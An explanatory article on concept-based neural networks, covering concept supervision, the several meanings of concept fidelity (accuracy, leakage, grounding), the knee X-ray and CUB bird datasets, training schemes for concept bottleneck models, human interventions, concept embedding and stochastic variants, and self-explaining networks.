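# Concept supervision and concept fidelity in concept-based neural networks

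## What concept supervision and concept fidelity mean

A concept-based neural network first estimates concepts, which are properties that people can name and judge, such as "has a black wing", and then computes its answer from those estimates. Concept supervision means training the first step on recorded values of the concepts, which usually come from people who looked at the same inputs. Concept fidelity is the degree to which the network's learned concepts represent the properties they are named after. A network trained with many concept labels can give good answers and still have low concept fidelity.

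To grade osteoarthritis, a wearing-down of the joint, from a knee X-ray, a radiologist looks for bone spurs and for narrowing of the space between the bones. An ordinary image network computes a grade directly from the pixels, without reporting either finding. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that outputs scores for ten such findings and computes the grade from those scores alone. The radiologist can read the scores and correct them. If the network gives a high bone-spur score to something she recognises as an image artefact, she can enter the correct value and get a new grade.

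The training data for such a network are triples (x, c, y). Here x is the input (the X-ray), y is the target (the grade), and c = (c₁, …, c_k) lists the concept annotations, one recorded value for each of k concepts. A concept encoder g maps the input to concept predictions, ĉ = g(x). A label predictor f maps those predictions to the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). Since f sees the input only through ĉ, the k concept values form a bottleneck. Task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches y, and concept accuracy how well ĉ matches c, averaged over the concepts. The annotations are necessary only during training; whether g and f then learn together or separately turns out to matter a good deal. (Notation varies. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, for instance, swap the letters f and g.)

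In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept score ĉⱼ with the correct value cⱼ and recomputes f. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the correct values from the dataset. The grade runs from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes a number inside the network, not the knee itself. In their example, swelling does not cause osteoarthritis, but supplying its true value can still improve the predicted grade because the two tend to occur together.

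The idea was in use by 2009, before it had its current name. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained classifiers for describable facial attributes such as age. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training images. Networks that predicted the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate than such systems. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) returned to concepts in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, with networks that can learn concepts without labels. Bottleneck models trained with concept labels followed in 2020.

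### What "fidelity" can refer to

Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for "bone spur" on an image of a knee. We can check whether the knee has a bone spur, whether the 0.9 encodes any information besides the presence of a spur, and whether the network computed it from the part of the image where the spur is. A network can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

The accuracy of the predicted concept values is the easiest part to check, and some authors count only that as fidelity. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses "concept fidelity" to mean how closely predicted concepts match the annotations. It lists this beside "task fidelity", meaning accurate answers, and "intervenability", meaning that answers improve as people supply correct concepts. Under that definition, 97% concept accuracy is enough for a network to have high concept fidelity.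 However, Koh and colleagues pointed out that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

Extra information in a concept's representation is called leakage. To expose leakage, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with an "oracle", a predictor that receives only the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck carries only the concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle. When g and f trained together, the model did far better for every one of the ten concepts. In the most extreme case, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the model's was 0.44, close to the 0.42 that the same kind of model reached with all ten concepts.

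When g was instead trained on the concept labels alone and f on the true concepts, the errors stayed near the oracle's (0.79 in the same case). For some concepts this model was also slightly better than the oracle, so the encoder passes on a little extra information even when it isn't trained on the grade. The large gains came only when the grade was used to train the encoder.

Researchers disagree about whether a network should be free of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary for accurate and correctable models when the concepts do not cover everything the task needs. On this view, only some forms of leakage are a problem, and a leakage score alone does not show which form a model has.

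Grounding concerns the evidence a model uses to predict a concept. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output, for concepts that their bird models had predicted correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They conceded that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to this job, so the maps are only suggestive. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines grounding without saliency maps. The local region of a concept is a smallest set of input features that suffices to predict it, and a model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept prediction. A model that detects "red fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl fails this test, no matter how often it is correct.

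Raman and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from leakage, and each can occur without the other. A network might recognise a bird's species from its head and feet and output a correct, bare "yes" for "curved beak". That "yes" carries no extra information, but the network did not use the beak to produce it. Conversely, a score for the presence of a bone spur might rise with the size of the spur. The score is based on the right pixels, but it also gives the label predictor information about severity that a yes-or-no concept does not contain.

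Bad grounding can spoil corrections as well as explanations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of species. When a person then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value has a different meaning from the one the predictor learned.

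The literature on self-explaining networks uses "faithful", "fidelity" and "grounding" in other senses. These networks give each concept a relevance score for each input, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call an explanation "faithful" if the scores reflect how much each feature matters to the output. The usual test removes features one at a time and checks whether the prediction drops most for those with high relevance. This sense concerns the link from concepts to answer, so a network could be perfectly faithful about a concept that nobody can name. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "fidelity" for the requirement that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. This requirement is in tension with freedom from leakage, since a concept layer that carries extra information about the task satisfies it. They use "grounding" to mean that people can readily understand the concept. *What's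 in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, uses "concept grounding" for the process of detecting concepts in data.

*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) uses "fidelity" in another sense. Its fidelity score is the number of concepts that two inputs of the same class share, divided by the number that at least one of them shows. The score measures consistency within a class and requires no concept labels. A network whose "concepts" merely encoded the class would get a perfect score, and in the reported experiments the number of concepts equals the number of classes. The other definitions try to rule out such concepts.

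With so many meanings in circulation, it helps to know what each kind of evidence can reach:

- Mathematical analysis of the training loss shows what the loss rewards, which bears mostly on leakage.
- Measures of the learned concepts differ among themselves: concept accuracy tests values, leakage scores test for extra information, and masking part of an image tests grounding.
- Experiments that change the weight on the concept labels, remove concepts, or add a side channel (a path from input to answer that avoids the concepts) bear on values and leakage.
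- Corrupting the labels, or comparing human labels with labels from another model, mainly tests values.
- Audits of real annotations check the yardstick itself, since concept accuracy means little if the labels are wrong. Some also test grounding.
- Studies with people ask whether anyone can make use of the concepts, which none of the definitions above guarantees.

The result of an intervention depends on more than one item in the list. A correction can fail to help because of leakage, because of bad grounding, or because f handles true concept values poorly, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

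### The knee X-rays and the birds

Two datasets recur throughout this research, largely because Koh and colleagues used both. The first comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each data point is one knee at one visit. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard X-ray measure of severity. The concepts are ordinal, meaning that radiologists graded them in ordered steps.

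Radiologists assessed 18 such concepts. Koh and colleagues discarded eight, among them cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them. The remaining ten are bone spurs at four sites, hardening of the bone at the same four sites, and joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Two readers judged joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling some disagreements. Only one reader judged each of the other concepts.

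Except for joint space narrowing, the study recorded these findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so a zero for "bone spur" can mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody graded it. As a result, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving a scale of 0 to 3.

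The other dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Each photograph originally came with 312 binary attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. One crowdworker, not a birding expert, judged each image and recorded how certain each judgement was, down to "not observable". The dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts, which makes it useful for testing grounding.

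Crowdworkers disagreed about fine distinctions, such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", they gave that label to all of them. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species after the vote.

### Labels for each image and labels for each class

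That vote replaced CUB's per-image labels with class-level ones, so all photographs of a species share the same concept values, even a photograph in which the bird's legs are hidden. The knee concepts are instance-level: someone judged each X-ray separately, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Class-level labels take little work to collect, and the field has used them since its beginnings. Lampert and colleagues took theirs from a table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each kind of animal. But class-level labels can be wrong about a particular image. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's agree with the original per-image judgements for only about 82% of the image-concept pairs.

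The difference matters most for grounding. Saralajew and colleagues point out that with class-level labels, a network that recognises a crow can get all 112 concepts right by predicting them from the class. Training does not favour using the wing in the image to predict concepts about the wing. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that, as one would expect, class-level labels led to very similar saliency maps for all the concepts on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. A result about grounding on CUB may therefore reflect the labels as much as the architecture.

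### Complete concept sets

A concept set is complete if it contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the task. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this in the notation of information theory as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y. His example of an incomplete set is one that omits "scales" when the task is to recognise reptiles.

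The knee concepts are fairly close to complete. When Margeloiu and colleagues gave a predictor the true values of all ten, its error was only 0.16. The low error makes sense because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. The filled-in zeros probably help too, because participants who never reached grade 2 are all at the bottom of the merged scale and all have zeros for every concept except joint space narrowing.

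Whether CUB's concept set is complete depends on which labels are used. The class-level labels give each species its own combination of values, so they determine the species and the set is complete by construction. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the per-image concept labels alone identified the right species 37.5% of the time. These labels are noisy, so a network that sees the photograph could exceed that accuracy, but one whose concepts carried only what the annotators recorded would have trouble getting far above it. Knab and colleagues note that when a concept set is incomplete, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck, which lowers task accuracy, or leaks through.

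## How concept bottleneck models are trained on annotations

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit the concept encoder g and the label predictor f to triples of input, concept annotations and answer, and most later models use one of these or a close variant. All three use the same two kinds of loss. The task loss L_Y(ŷ, y) measures how far the predicted answer is from the target, and the concept loss Lⱼ(ĉⱼ, cⱼ) measures how far the prediction of concept j is from its annotation. The formulas give the loss for a single training example, and training minimises the sum over all examples.

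### Three ways to fit the two parts

In independent training, g learns to match the annotations, while f separately learns to compute the answer from the annotations themselves:

g minimises Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y).

In use, f receives g(x) in place of c, so it has to work with estimated concepts although it learned from recorded ones.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on g's outputs:

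f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed.

This lets f adjust to the encoder's mistakes. If g is bad at detecting hardened bone, for example, f can learn to give that score little weight. The answer y still has no influence on g.

In joint training it does. Both parts learn at once from a weighted sum:

g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The factor λ > 0 is the supervision weight. The gradient of the task loss now passes back through f into g, so training will move a concept score away from its annotation whenever that lowers the task loss by more than λ times the increase in concept loss.

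As λ approaches 0, the concept term vanishes, leaving an ordinary network with a layer of k units that are not tied to concepts such as bone spurs. Koh and colleagues used such a network as their "standard" model. The narrow layer had little effect on accuracy by itself. On the bird dataset, the standard model got the species wrong 17.5% of the time with the layer and 17.3% without it. As λ becomes very large, the concept loss alone determines g, and f learns from the concepts g predicts, which makes this the sequential scheme rather than the independent one.

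The three schemes had the following test errors. The X-ray figures are root mean squared errors, with the grade on its scale from 0 to 3 and each concept rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The bird figures are percentages of wrong answers.

| Training | Grade error (X-rays) | Species error (birds) | Concept error (X-rays) | Concept error (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
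| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard (no concept labels) | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

On the X-rays, the choice of scheme hardly matters, and all three do at least as well as the standard network. On the birds, joint training recovers most of the accuracy that the other two schemes lose. Its concept predictions are also slightly better, even though it lets g drift from the annotations, because with class-level labels, recognising the species helps the encoder predict the concepts. The table doesn't show how much of the gain in task accuracy came from better concepts and how much from extra information in the scores.

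No scheme has since become standard. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 108 works up to early 2026. Of these, 50 use joint training, 50 use sequential training, and 18 use independent training, with some using more than one; four need no training. About half of the sequential entries use CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. When the encoder is already trained, it is natural to leave it unchanged and train only what comes after it. According to the survey, one practical reason independent training is rarer is that f also needs concept labels, which are often unavailable.

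### Why λ values from different papers are hard to compare

Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds by searching for the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. The smaller λ does not mean that the bird model had a hundredth of the supervision.

The formula sums the loss over concepts, so the effect of a given weight depends on the number of concepts. With 112 bird concepts, a weight of 0.01 on the sum equals a weight of 1.12 on the average concept loss. With ten knee concepts, a weight of 1 on the sum equals a weight of 10 on the average. The two weights therefore differ by a factor of 100 when applied to the sum, but only by a factor of about 9 when converted to weights on the average.

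The losses also have different scales. The X-ray model uses squared error throughout, so always predicting the mean of a concept with standard deviation 1 gives a loss of about 1. The bird model uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 200 species gives a loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3, while assigning a probability of 0.5 to a binary concept gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or about 78 for all 112 concepts. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces the concept total to 0.78, so the task still contributes far more than the concepts to an untrained bird model's loss.

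Class weighting also changes the scale of the loss. A typical bird concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so an encoder could do well by nearly always predicting "no". Koh and colleagues therefore gave the rarer "yes" labels more weight within each concept's loss.

Other papers use different notation. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sums the concept loss over concepts, as Koh and colleagues did. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses a different architecture and a concept loss weight of 5 on the same 112 bird concepts. Its formula writes the concept loss as one cross-entropy term, which could be an average or a sum over concepts. If it is an average, each concept has about four and a half times the weight it had in Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper, and if it is a sum, each has 500 times the weight. *Stochastic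 Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) applies its weight λ₁ to the task loss, so a larger λ₁ means relatively less concept supervision. Dividing this loss by λ₁ gives the equivalent concept loss weight in Koh and colleagues' notation, 1/λ₁.

Values of λ can be compared within one paper, where only λ changes. Comparing them across papers would require converting each value to a weight per concept and then checking the loss scales.

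### What passes through the bottleneck

For the X-rays, the bottleneck simply contains estimated severity scores. For yes-or-no concepts, the encoder first produces a logit ℓⱼ, an unbounded score that the sigmoid function turns into a probability: p̂ⱼ = σ(ℓⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓⱼ)). A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%. The designer can then pass on any of three things to f:

- a hard bottleneck passes on a binary value, usually 1 if p̂ⱼ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise;
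- a soft bottleneck passes on the probability p̂ⱼ;
- a logit bottleneck passes on ℓⱼ itself.

The terminology varies between papers. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "soft" for probabilities, as here, but also define hard models as trained independently and soft and logit models as trained jointly. Vandenhirtz and colleagues call the logit version "soft". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use "Boolean" for hard and "fuzzy" for soft.

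Koh and colleagues passed logits to the label predictor f in their sequential and joint bird models because this gave better accuracy. When they connected f to the probabilities instead, the joint model's species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder, since it flattens large scores towards 0 or 1. Using binary values can lower accuracy further. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding the concept predictions on CUB substantially lowered the accuracy of a plain bottleneck, although the network had learned the concepts about as well as before. The label predictor had evidently been using the values between 0 and 1. Some of the information in those values is uncertainty about whether the bird has a black wing, and some may be leakage.

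Continuous values are by far the most common choice in the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed.

### How a person corrects a concept

During training, the network converts an internal score into a concept value. When someone intervenes by supplying a concept value, the network must convert it back into a matching score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that bottleneck models usually link the two with a fixed sigmoid for this reason.

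The person's answer replaces the binary value in a hard bottleneck and the probability in a soft one, where "yes" becomes 1 and "no" becomes 0. In the knee model, the person's severity scores likewise replace the predicted ones.

No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a "yes" or "no" cannot be converted directly into a logit. Koh and colleagues instead use the logits that the encoder produces for concept j over the training set. They set ℓⱼ to the 5th percentile of those logits for a "no" and to the 95th for a "yes". The inserted value then strongly indicates the answer but stays within the range that f has encountered.

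Under this rule, a person's "yes" can be a weak signal when the concept is rare. A bird concept may hold for as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. If the encoder ranks all images correctly for such a concept, the 95th percentile falls among the lowest scores of the images that show it, and the network receives that low score as the "yes". Vandenhirtz and colleagues also note that the encoder's original logit may already be more extreme than the percentile, in which case confirming the concept would make the network less sure of it.

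Koh and colleagues called the rule ad hoc and suspected that it partly explained why interventions on the bird task worked less well in sequential and joint models than in independent ones. The model that passed on probabilities supports this suspicion, because it responded better to corrections even though it was less accurate before them.

Percentiles cannot be the whole explanation, since the knee models don't use them. There, too, the independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were replaced, and a slightly higher error than the others when none were. Its label predictor was trained on recorded concepts, which are what an intervention supplies, while the other two were trained on the encoder's estimates. A user who enters 1 for "black wing" may not know that the encoder usually outputs about 0.8 when the wing is black, and f may respond strangely to the 1. The form of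 f also matters. When Koh and colleagues replaced their small multi-layer label predictor for knees with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain, even though task and concept accuracy had been similar before anyone intervened.

In the bird task, one correction usually changes several concept values at once. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate binary concepts, so the simulated expert gives the wing colour and the program sets the whole group. If the dataset marks a body part as not visible, the program enters "no" for that part's concepts, regardless of the species label. In the knee task, the researchers always started with the concept whose correction had helped most on validation data. For birds, they picked groups at random, and accuracy did not rise much until they had corrected several, probably because many of the groups were irrelevant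 to the bird at hand.

### Concept embedding models

A model that represents each concept with a single number can carry little information beyond what the annotators recorded. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues represented each concept with a vector instead, while trying to keep the ability to intervene on concepts.

Their network first computes a general representation h of the input. For every concept j, two small layers turn h into two vectors of length m: vⱼ⁺ stands for the concept being present and vⱼ⁻ for its being absent. A scoring layer, shared by all concepts, looks at both vectors and outputs the probability p̂ⱼ that the concept is present. The network then mixes them:

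vⱼ = p̂ⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − p̂ⱼ) vⱼ⁻.

The label predictor receives all k mixed vectors side by side. With 112 bird concepts and m = 16, that is 1,792 numbers where an ordinary bottleneck has 112. The whole network trains jointly on

L_Y(f(v₁, …, v_k), y) + α · CE(c, p̂),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the annotations and the predicted probabilities, and α plays the part of λ.

The annotations supervise p̂ⱼ, but f takes vⱼ as input. In a soft bottleneck these are the same quantity. Here, the concept loss requires only that the correct yes-or-no label be recoverable from the pair of vectors, and it does not constrain what else they contain.

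To intervene, a person sets p̂ⱼ to 0 or 1, without needing a percentile. If the network gave "black wing" a probability of 0.1 but the wing is black, the correction changes f's input for this concept from 0.1 vⱼ⁺ + 0.9 vⱼ⁻ to vⱼ⁺. But the network computed vⱼ⁺ from the same image, so any information vⱼ⁺ contains about this particular bird still reaches f.

A procedure called RandInt also prepares the network for interventions during training. It replaces each p̂ⱼ by its annotation with probability 0.25, independently of the others. When a replacement occurs, the task loss updates only the vector that matches the true value, while the concept loss still updates both. On CUB, RandInt slightly reduced accuracy without interventions but made interventions much more effective. It did not help the ordinary bottlenecks used for comparison.

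The extra capacity of concept embedding models helps when binary concepts don't determine the task label. In one artificial dataset, the two concepts indicate whether each of two hidden arrows points in the same general direction as a reference arrow. The task is to decide whether the hidden arrows point in the same general direction as each other, which can't always be determined from the two concepts. Concept embedding models outperform hard and soft bottlenecks on this task by up to 45%.

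Researchers disagree about whether those vectors still represent the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the model stays interpretable because all information flows through supervised concepts. Parisini and colleagues object that a vector trained only to show whether a concept is present can also hold any amount of information about the task label. The original experiments give this objection some support. Among birds that share the concept "has white wings", the vectors for that concept formed smaller clusters by species. The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections well, which its designers attribute to task information remaining in the "incorrect" vectors. They consider this a strength, but it is a reason for caution if the "has white wings" vector is meant to represent only that concept.

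### Uncertain and related concepts

The models described so far give each concept one estimate and treat each correction separately. If a person tells the network that a bird is mainly yellow, its estimate for "yellow crown" does not change, even though the two usually occur together.

Probabilistic bottlenecks address the uncertainty. As Knab and colleagues describe them, the encoder predicts a distribution for each concept, draws samples from it, and compares the samples with learned reference points for "present" and "absent". A wide distribution indicates high uncertainty about the concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that this design does not model correlations between concepts, so a correction still affects only the concept a person corrects.

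Their own stochastic bottleneck adds those terms. For each input x, the encoder predicts a mean logit for every concept, μ(x), and a covariance matrix, Σ(x), which describes how the logits vary together. The network draws logits η from a multivariate normal distribution with this mean and covariance, converts them to probabilities, and samples a 0 or 1 for each concept. The label predictor receives only these binary values, and the model averages its predictions over many draws. Because the jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the researchers used a standard approximation that treats it as smooth during backpropagation, which allowed joint training with a hard bottleneck. The concept loss is lower when the predicted distribution makes the annotations more likely, and a further penalty discourages unnecessary dependencies between concepts.

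When a person corrects a set S of concepts, the mean logits of the remaining concepts R shift according to the usual rule for normal distributions:

new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S).

Here η′_S are the corrected logits. In an invented example, the logits for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a correction moves the logit for "mainly yellow" from −1 to 2, a shift of 3, the logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, from −0.5 to 1.9. The corresponding probability rises from 38% to 87%.

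A bad choice of η′_S now does more damage than in a plain logit bottleneck because it also affects the predictions for related concepts. If the percentile rule lowers a logit that was already high, it moves those predictions in the wrong direction too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore search for corrected logits within a confidence region around the prediction, and only in the direction that the person indicated. The label predictor receives the person's binary answer directly, so the corrected logits are used only to update the other concepts.

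Two later designs extend the idea. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance predictor to a trained bottleneck, so a correction to one concept spreads to others without retraining the rest of the model. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) puts unnamed extra variables into the same distribution as the concepts, so correcting a concept also updates information the annotations do not cover.

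### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

A post-hoc bottleneck starts from an ordinary network that is already trained and keeps it frozen. It uses the concept labels to find a direction for each concept in the network's internal representation, so that inputs with the concept lie further along that direction than inputs without it. The position of a new input along these directions gives its concept scores, and a simple label predictor, usually linear, learns to compute the answer from them. This resembles sequential training, except that the concept labels only select directions in the existing representation and do not shape it.

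A pretrained network may not represent the needed concepts well enough for a post-hoc model to use. Koh and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to predict concepts from their standard networks' representations. Their best error was 0.68 on the knee concepts, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9.3% on the bird concepts, against roughly 3%. A richer pretrained network might do better, but labels added after training can't recover a concept the network never learned to represent. Marcou and colleagues describe how some post-hoc models make up for lost accuracy by adding the output of a second predictor, which uses the full representation, to the concept-based prediction. This allows information that bypasses the concepts to affect the final prediction.

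### The same labels without a bottleneck

Concept labels can also improve a network that has no bottleneck. In multitask learning, a shared representation h feeds one output for the concepts and another for the answer. The loss is L_Y(f(h), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(h), cⱼ), which differs from joint training only in that f takes h as input instead of the concept predictions.

Of the ways Koh and colleagues used the bird concept labels, training a multitask network gave the most accurate species predictions. Its error was 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the joint bottleneck. On the X-rays its error was 0.425, between those of the standard network and the joint bottleneck. Training on concept labels adds useful information about the task to the shared representation, and the network can use it without having to make its predictions from 112 concept scores alone.

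But no path leads from the concept output to the answer. Suppose such a network predicts a bone spur and a severe grade, and the radiologist changes the spur to "absent". The grade stays the same. For the same reason, even an accurate spur prediction does not explain the grade. Feeding the predicted concepts to f alongside the input would let corrections have some effect, though f could still use evidence of the spur from the X-ray itself.

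## How self-explaining networks are trained with and without annotations

The original self-explaining network computes its answer from concepts that nobody has labeled, whereas a multitask network has labeled concepts that don't influence its answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola developed the design from linear regression, in which each feature has a fixed coefficient that shows how much the feature adds to the prediction. To make this model more flexible, they had a neural network compute new coefficients for every input and replaced raw features, such as pixels, with learned concepts.

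### A linear model with changing weights

For an input x, a concept encoder h outputs k scores, and a second network outputs a relevance θᵢ(x) for each of them. The answer is the weighted sum

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x).

The explanation of an answer is the list of concept scores and their relevances. If a concept has a score of 0.8 and a relevance of 2, it adds 1.6 to the output. In classification, each concept has a separate relevance for each class, so the same pen stroke can count for "7" and against "2".

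Since θ is itself a deep network, this form guarantees very little. Suppose one concept score is always 1. Its relevance could then compute the whole answer, and the explanation would consist of one large number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their remedy is a stability penalty:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖.

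The gradient ∇ₓf(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the Jacobian J_h(x) describes how the concept scores respond. If the relevances θ(x) were constant, the gradient would equal θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x). By the product rule, the difference between the two is Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), the part of the output's response that comes from changes in the relevances. Suppose there is a single concept with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that the output is x². At x = 3, the relevance is 3 and the gradient is 6, so the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. Raising the concept by 0.1 from there adds about 0.6 to the output, while a reader would expect 0.3 from the relevance.

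The full training loss is

L_Y(f(x), y) + λL_θ + ξL_h(x, x̂).

L_Y is the usual task loss. Here λ sets the weight on stability, not the weight on concept labels as in the joint bottleneck loss. In the last term, a decoder reconstructs the input x from the concept scores alone, and L_h measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. Penalizing this error keeps information about the input in the concept layer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also encourage sparsity, so that only a few concepts are active for any one input and the concepts overlap less. Their formula has no separate term for sparsity, although their appendix uses ξ for the "sparsity strength".

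### Explicitness, faithfulness and stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged the resulting explanations by three criteria. One is explicitness, which means that people can understand an explanation immediately. They assessed it by inspecting each concept's prototypes, the training images that score highest on that concept. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one concept's prototypes shared the diagonal stroke of a 7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the concepts mostly followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network misclassified one deer as a ship, apparently because a blue background counted against "deer". This finding is useful, but the researchers chose the name "blue background" after looking at the pictures.

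To test faithfulness, the match between relevance and actual influence on the output, they set one relevance at a time to zero and correlated the drop in the predicted class's probability with the relevance scores. The architecture largely guarantees a good result, because removing concept i lowers the class score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, whatever the concept is.

Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. For a given input x, they searched the neighbourhood for the x′ with the largest ratio ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖. Their network was consistently more stable than methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features in a model that is already trained, but it had the advantage of being trained with a closely related penalty. The penalty reduced accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. Sinha and Zhang nevertheless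 list lost accuracy among the main limitations of unsupervised concept models, and attribute it to heavy regularisation of the concepts.

### Why the concepts have no names

None of these terms refers to a human concept, and a small calculation shows how much freedom that leaves. Imagine a self-explaining network for knees that has learned a score s for bone spurs and a score n for joint space narrowing, with relevances a and b. A second network could use the mixtures u = s + n and v = s − n, with relevances (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Its output is

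(a + b)/2 · (s + n) + (a − b)/2 · (s − n) = as + bn,

the same as before. A decoder can work out s and n from u and v, so the reconstruction is just as good. The stability penalty does not change either, since both of its terms keep their values. The same holds for any fixed mixture that can be undone.

Sparsity could favour s and n over the mixtures if knees often showed one finding without the other. Even then, the loss would be the same whichever unit represented spurs, and a sparse unit could just as well respond to a marker that some clinics place on their X-rays. The prototypes can't affect what the units learn because they are chosen after training. Sinha and Zhang cite a network trained on dashboard-camera images in which background features dominated the concepts and the network didn't use red lights.

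Under certain conditions, a network can provably recover the true concepts without labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) gives two examples, that only one concept is active at a time and that the data come from several environments, but warns that such conditions might not hold at scale. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), even weak supervision on the concepts often allows much more general assumptions about how the data arose.

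### What a probe can recover

Koh and colleagues used the knee X-rays to test whether a network learns the right concepts even when it isn't given their names. Without using concept labels, they trained a self-explaining network with ten concept units to predict the grade. It had the same kind of image network as their bottleneck models. They then fitted linear probes, which predict each radiological finding from a weighted combination of the ten units.

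The average concept error was 0.676, about the same as for probes on the standard network and well above the bottlenecks' 0.53. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1, so the probes captured roughly half of the variation in the findings and the bottlenecks a little over 70%. Training for reconstruction, sparsity and stability did not make the findings noticeably easier to read out, although the standard network's best probe could use a layer with many more than ten units.

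The experiment was small, with two random seeds, and the self-explaining network treated the grade as a set of classes while the bottlenecks treated it as a number. Koh and colleagues could not run the original code on the bird dataset because it needed too much memory.

If a linear probe has a high error, no weighted sum of the units gives the concept accurately, though the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. A low error shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to reach its answer. Koh and colleagues therefore call probe accuracy necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network after training. Even with a good probe for "narrow joint space", it is unclear how to change that one concept inside the network and see whether the grade changes.

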